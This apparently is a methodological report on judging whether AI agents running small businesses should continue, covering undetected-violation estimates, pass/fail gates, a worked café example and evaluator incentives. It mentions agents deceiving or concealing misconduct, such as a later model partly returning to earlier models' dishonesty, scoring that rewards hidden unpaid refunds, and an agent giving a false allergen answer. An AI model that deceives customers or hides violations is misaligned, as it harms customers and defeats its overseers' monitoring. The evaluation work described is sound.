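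For a shop with 20,000 transactions a year, a rate of 1% would mean 200 violations. If the checks catch only 80% of violations, the limit rises to about 1.25%. The limit applies only to the kind of case the evaluator checked. If just 12 of the 300 cases were refund requests, the agent could be mishandling up to 22% of refunds.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper limit as a best guess, in order to be cautious, can backfire in later calculations. They recommend including what is already known in the estimate. For example, suppose an agent committed no violations in 300 checks at a new shop, but six in 300 comparable checks at another. The combined rate is six in 600, or 1%, which is a better forecast for the new shop than zero if the two shops are similar.

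### Undetected fraud in large companies

The best evidence on how much business misconduct stays hidden comes from companies run by people. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also examined these companies closely.

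Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients, which had come under extra scrutiny, with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the scrutiny could not have deterred it, and that came to light by the end of 2003. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and the scrutiny exposed everything at the Andersen clients, then the exposure rate at the other companies divided by the rate at the Andersen clients gives the share of fraud that is normally detected.

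For the two measures on which full exposure was most plausible, the share of frauds detected was 33%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. Other measures gave 47% and 52%. On average, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% committing such fraud in any year, detected or not, with an interval from 7% to 14%. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, earlier research put the figure between 10% and 18%.

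Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures from before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with. When they repeated the test for 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the groups no longer differed significantly. The assumption that all fraud at the Andersen clients was exposed is less realistic, but if some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is below 33%. The cases are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before a court could rule on intent.

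The one-third figure shouldn't be applied to AI agents. Dyck and colleagues studied companies with more than $750 million in assets, which lawyers have a financial reason to pursue. Their estimate for one measure of securities fraud fell from 47% to 29% among smaller public companies, and a café is far smaller than those. But an agent, unlike a human manager, leaves a transcript of every message and much of its reasoning, so some of its lies may be easier to find.

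Evaluators can still use the method, and can choose the closely examined group at random. Suppose 100 businesses run by agents are under ordinary monitoring, and the evaluator randomly picks 20 for a full audit of the past six months. Ordinary monitoring finds violations at eight of the other 80 (10%), and the audit finds them at six of the 20 (30%), so monitoring detects about a third of the businesses with violations. With so few businesses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 85%.

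### Harms that appear after the trial

Some harms can't be found during a trial because they haven't happened yet. In the "Happy Hour" incident at one of Andon Labs' vending machines, a customer ended up with $48,987 in unspent store credit. The business had about $1,001 in its account, and all seven machines had sold only about $14,000 of goods. If the trial had ended that evening, the bank balance would have looked healthy, but the business would still have had to honor the credit when the customer next went shopping.

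The legal time limits for claims show how long a problem can take to surface.

| Possible late harm | How long a claim can take |
|---|---|
| A customer disputes a card payment | Often up to 120 days |
| Goods sold in the EU turn out to be faulty | At least two years |
| A worker in California claims unpaid minimum wages | Three years |
| California demands unpaid sales tax | Usually three years, or eight if the shop filed no return |

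Few evaluators can keep watching for eight years, so they should look for these harms early. A payroll check in the final week can reveal underpaid wages long before a worker claims them. The operator can also ask an accountant to review the tax returns, and can contact customers instead of waiting for them to write.

For harms that take time to appear, the evaluator can estimate how many reports are still to come. If half of all payment disputes in earlier trials arrived within 30 days, nine disputes by day 30 suggest about 18 in total. Someone must keep the business's mailbox, bank account and records open for at least the 120 days that card disputes can take. The evaluator should also set dates for later checks and name the person who will do them, because the staff will have moved on to other work.

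The MMM-Bench trial ended on 3 December 2026, so customers may be able to dispute their payments until early April 2027. A builder who bought an energy-code report from Rescheck Desk, one of the trial's companies, might learn of a mistake only when a city official rejects the plans. The 15 companies made only 12 sales, so one person could phone every buyer in the spring.

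## Reaching and reporting a verdict

At the end of a trial, the evaluator has a profit figure, a list of violations and an estimate of how many more went unnoticed. The operator needs a decision on whether the agent should keep running the business.

### Why a single score misleads

A weighted score averages an agent's marks for profit, compliance and avoiding harm. Suppose agent A scores 90, 40 and 50 on these, and agent B scores 50, 95 and 90. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, B wins by 71.5 to 67. With weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, A wins by 71.5 to about 67. The winner depends on the weights, and no fact could settle which weights are right. The same compliance score of 40 could also result from ten late forms or from one poisoned customer.

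Subtracting expected penalties from profit seems more objective because everything is in dollars. But suppose an agent withholds $900 in refunds, and there is a 5% chance that a regulator will notice and impose a $5,000 penalty:

$900 − (0.05 × $5,000) = $650

The agent gains $650 by keeping its customers' money. If it hides the unpaid refunds well enough to cut the risk to 1%, its score rises to $850, so this method rewards concealment. At a 1% risk, the penalty would have to reach $90,000 to cancel the gain.

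The evaluator could instead treat the $900 as a debt to customers, which turns the gain into a loss of $250. That works for refunds, but nobody can say how much to deduct if the agent wrongly tells a customer that a sandwich contains no nuts and the customer happens not to be allergic. Expected penalties help forecast an operator's legal costs, but they should not be part of the verdict.

With gates, an agent's profit counts only if the agent meets set conditions on law and harm. But an evaluator who barely looks for violations will find few, and the agent will pass. A gate therefore needs a minimum amount of checking, and it should apply to both the violations found and the highest plausible violation rate.

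### How often human-run firms break the rules

The main objection to gates is that hardly any business would pass them. In 2017 and 2018, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specialists visited 851 restaurants and checked up to ten food-safety practices in each. The FDA (2023) reported that only 8% of fast-food restaurants and 2% of full-service ones had no breaches. A gate that allowed no breaches would have failed nearly all of them.

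Pay rules show a similar pattern. *A Fracturing Wage Floor* (Kim and Fallick, 2026) used a US household survey to estimate that 5% of the workers entitled to a minimum wage in the ten largest states earned less than it in 2025, the highest rate on record. The true rate is probably higher because the estimate leaves out city minimum wages. The paper cites a study in which San Francisco's violation rate tripled once researchers counted the city's own minimum. *Wage Theft in the Fast Food Industry* (Galvin and Barnes, 2025) used the same survey to estimate that employers in the Los Angeles area underpaid 19% of fast-food workers between 2019 and 2024, by an average of $2.53 an hour.

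Online sellers do no better. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that 30% of 314 traders presented discounts incorrectly during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. An earlier check by the European Commission (2025) found that 52% of 356 sellers of second-hand goods may have breached consumer law.

A workable pass/fail rule has to consider both how serious a breach is and how the agent responds to it. Failing an agent only for serious breaches, the usual proposal, helps with late forms but is not enough on its own, because the restaurants' most common failings can make customers ill. About 62% of the fast-food restaurants kept some chilled food too warm, and in 59% somebody failed to wash their hands properly. A warm fridge should be recorded as a breach and fixed, but an agent should fail if it knows the fridge is warm and keeps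 selling the chicken.

| Grade | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A form filed two days late | Fix it, and compare the rate with human-run firms |
| Moderate | An unpaid refund | Repay it, and limit the agent if its rate is clearly above that of human-run firms |
| Serious | A false answer about allergens, a lie to an official, or a known danger left in place | One case is enough to prevent a pass |

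### Making the comparison fair

Comparing an agent with inspection figures can make it look better than it is. The US Department of Labor found violations in nearly 85% of its restaurant investigations in fiscal year 2021, but investigators don't choose restaurants at random. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Eateries grilled as FWO and ATO inspect Gold Coast food outlets* (2026) lists anonymous reports from employees and past breaches among the Australian regulator's reasons for a visit. Its *$58,000 back-paid to Melbourne food staff* (2024) reports breaches at 26 of 32 food businesses in Melbourne, where the regulator also relied on tip-offs. A café that underpaid half its staff could seem ordinary next to those figures. An evaluator needs a random sample of firms for comparison, like the one the Department of Labor drew as a baseline for its rules on young workers.

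The comparison also has to involve similar businesses. Independent fast-food restaurants had an average of 3.82 practices out of compliance, against 2.43 for those in chains, so an independent café run by an agent should be compared with other independents. Wage surveys give the share of workers who are underpaid, which has to be converted to a share of businesses before it can inform a verdict on one business. If 19% of workers are underpaid, the share of cafés with two workers that underpay at least one of them is between 19%, if underpaid workers always share an employer, and 34% (1 − 0.81²), if each worker's chance of being underpaid is independent of the other's.

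The biggest source of unfairness in comparing an agent with human managers is that an evaluator can read every message the agent sent, while nobody reads all of a human manager's texts to the staff. Breaches that only a transcript could reveal should therefore be left out of the comparison, though they still count against the agent. The best solution is to pay one inspector to check the agent's café and several nearby cafés run by people in the same way.

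Even a fair comparison with human managers doesn't excuse a breach of the law. An operator owes a barista the full wage even if many neighbouring cafés underpay their staff. A human manager's mistakes also usually affect only one café, whereas an operator might put the same model in charge of a thousand, all of which could give customers the same wrong answer about whether a product contains nuts.

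### A verdict on an invented café

An agent has run a small counter-service café in a US city for 90 days, with two baristas. All the figures are invented.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales, excluding sales tax and refunds paid | $58,500 |
| Ingredients and packaging used | −$18,700 |
| Wages and payroll taxes | −$24,300 |
| Rent and equipment | −$11,100 |
| Model fees | −$1,800 |
| Supervisor's pay | −$1,800 |
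| **Profit before corrections** | **$800** |
| Unpaid wages | −$280 |
| Estimated unpaid refunds | −$108 |
| **Corrected profit** | **$412** |

A closed café would have lost $11,100 in rent and equipment costs. Three similar cafés with human managers made an average of $400 after paying the manager. One lost $2,900, and the other two made $400 and $3,700. The agent therefore did about as well as the human managers.

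That result is uncertain. The café's weekly profit had a standard deviation of $350, so if weeks are independent, chance alone could have put the 13-week total between about −$2,300 and $3,200. This range covers only week-to-week variation at this café. The human-run cafés differed from each other by as much as $6,600, and the agent's next café could differ from this one by as much.

The intervention log has 46 entries. The supervisor approved 34 routine requests, answered seven questions and blocked five orders that would have lost an estimated $1,900. If the supervisor had not blocked those orders, the café would have lost about $1,488 instead of making a $412 profit.

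The evaluator then looked for violations in four ways:

- **Refunds.** Customers made 120 valid claims. The evaluator checked a random 60 and found six unpaid, which implies about 12 in total, and plausibly anything from 7 to 21. At an average of $9, the café owes about $108. The human-run cafés failed to pay 5 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance.
- **Wages.** In interviews, the baristas mentioned 14 unpaid hours spent waiting for early deliveries. At $20 an hour, the operator owes them $280. Spread over all their hours, their pay still averaged $19.74, above the local minimum of $17, so a wage survey would have missed this.
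- **Hygiene.** An inspector found four of the FDA's ten practices out of compliance, close to the average for independent fast-food restaurants. The staff corrected all four the same day.
- **Allergens.** Test customers sent the agent 40 questions. It answered one falsely, writing that a pesto contained no nuts without opening the supplier's ingredient list, which named cashews.

One wrong answer in 40 is 2.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 13%. Real customers sent about 200 such questions during the trial. Nobody complained, but at those rates about five of the answers were probably wrong, and possibly as many as 26.

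The operator has three options. It should stop the agent if the agent deceived someone on purpose, repeated a serious breach after a correction, or poses a danger that no limit can reliably prevent. It can extend the agent's role, to a second café or to larger orders, only if the agent passes every gate and stays profitable without much help. Otherwise, it may let the agent continue with limits.

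This agent fails the gate because of the pesto. Its transcript shows carelessness but no intent to deceive, and a simple limit removes the danger, so the agent may continue for another 90 days. A barista will answer all allergen questions from a checked ingredient sheet, software will pay valid refunds under $20 automatically, and staff will clock in for deliveries. The supervisor will keep approving orders. The operator must also pay the baristas, review the other 60 refund claims, and write to every customer who asked about allergens.

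Before the agent answers such questions again, a copy of it should get 300 of them right in a row, which would put its error rate below about 1%. This café might well have passed on a weighted score, since it made a profit and its agent got 39 of the 40 answers right.

### A one-page report

The form below holds what another evaluator would need to challenge that decision. The entries are for the same café.

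| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Continue with limits for 90 days |
| Model | Exact version, unchanged throughout |
| Scaffold | Version 1.4 until day 38, then 1.5, which added a weekly stock count |
| Instructions | "Run the café profitably and obey the law"; full text attached |
| Rules | No hiring or dismissals, orders over $200 need approval, no messages to staff after 8 p.m. |
| Number of businesses | One, plus three human-run cafés for comparison |
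| Profit | $412, plausible range −$2,300 to $3,200 |
| Costs left out | Building the scaffold, the evaluator's time, free press coverage in week 2 |
| Intervention log | 46 entries, five blocked orders worth about $1,900; log attached |
| Detection effort | 60 of 120 refund claims, 40 test questions, two staff interviews, one inspection, full transcript read by an AI reviewer |
| Violations | Found and estimated numbers for each duty, with contested cases listed separately |
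| Incidents and repairs | Pesto answer on day 61, customers contacted on day 93; wages paid on day 94 |
| Interests | Who paid for the test, who owns the scaffold, who chose the evaluator |
| Valid until | Day 180, or any change of model |

The line on detection effort matters most when comparing two reports. Six unpaid refunds among 60 checked claims is worse than eight among 120, even though the second report lists more violations.

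### Who does the testing

Most published evidence on agent-run businesses comes from Andon Labs, which has several interests in the results. Its founders began by testing models for dangerous capabilities on behalf of Anthropic, according to The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a podcast summary. The company's vending machines are in the offices of AI firms. Since September 2026 it has also offered outsiders Pion, its platform for agent-run companies, which gives agents email, a phone, banking, a browser and secure computers.

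These interests create opposing incentives. A firm that works for developers may hesitate to embarrass them, and a firm that sells a platform for autonomous companies benefits if agents look capable. But a firm known for finding safety problems attracts attention by reporting alarming failures. Andon Labs has published plenty of results that are unflattering to both its clients and its product. In its August 2025 safety report, it admitted that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff. All 15 companies in MMM-Bench, which ran on Pion, lost money.

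Outsiders can't check the results even when a company reports them candidly. Andon Labs reasonably shortened and anonymised the conversations in its safety report, but readers can't tell how typical they are. Fortune described the machine at Anthropic as a business that an agent ran "with no human input", which is hard to reconcile with the regular intervention. If a log were published, readers could check the description against it. Epoch AI takes its Vending-Bench 2 results from Andon Labs' own leaderboard, so its page is not a replication. MMM-Bench tested models on Pion, the company's own platform, so a fault in the platform could look like a fault in a model.

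An outsider with the bank statements could recalculate profit and see whether refunds went out. The complete transcripts would show whether the published excerpts are typical and whether an agent lied or forgot, and a second reviewer could search them for violations the first missed. The intervention log would show how much of the work humans did. Since these records contain private data, the operator can give an auditor confidential access instead of publishing them. The auditor should choose which cases to examine, and the auditor's fee should not depend on the verdict.

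An evaluator with a stake in the result can still produce trustworthy work if others can repeat it. Galvin and Barnes received support from the Service Employees International Union, which has an interest in findings about underpaid workers, but they used government survey data and described their method, so a sceptic can redo the calculation.

Pion could greatly increase the amount of evidence. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, reports that Andon Labs accepts that many unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and says strong automatic monitoring has to come first. The summary describes the planned safeguards as still rather abstract. If users publish only their successes, results from a thousand businesses could also be more misleading than results from one café. Andon Labs could prevent this by listing every business on the day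 it opens and later reporting what happened to each, including those that closed.

### When to test again

A verdict applies to one model in one scaffold under one set of rules. Newer models are usually better at business, so a failing verdict can become outdated. Andon Labs' first agent at Anthropic lost money, but according to technews, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. A passing verdict may not hold for a newer model either. Andon Labs found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 in its simulation, but the later Claude Fable 5 partly returned to earlier models' misconduct, so an operator who upgraded because of the first result would have got a more dishonest agent.

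| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, even from the same developer | The simulation and all conduct tests, then a live period with the original limits back in place |
| New instructions, tools or memory | Tests of every duty the change could affect |
| Power to hire, borrow or place larger orders | Tests of those decisions, including attempts to trick the agent |
| A new city or a new law | The duty list, and tests of any duties added to it |
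| No known change | A smaller test every year, because customers learn new tricks |

A model's provider may also change it without telling the operator. To detect this, the operator can give a copy of the agent the same 50 routine cases every week, such as refund requests and late deliveries from suppliers, and order a new test if the agent's decisions change more than usual.

Repeating the full evaluation whenever the model changes would discourage upgrades that make a business safer. The café's rent, customers and suppliers stay the same, so the evaluator can keep that part of the accounts and focus on testing the new model's conduct. A copy of the new model could answer all 300 allergen questions in an afternoon, without putting customers at risk.
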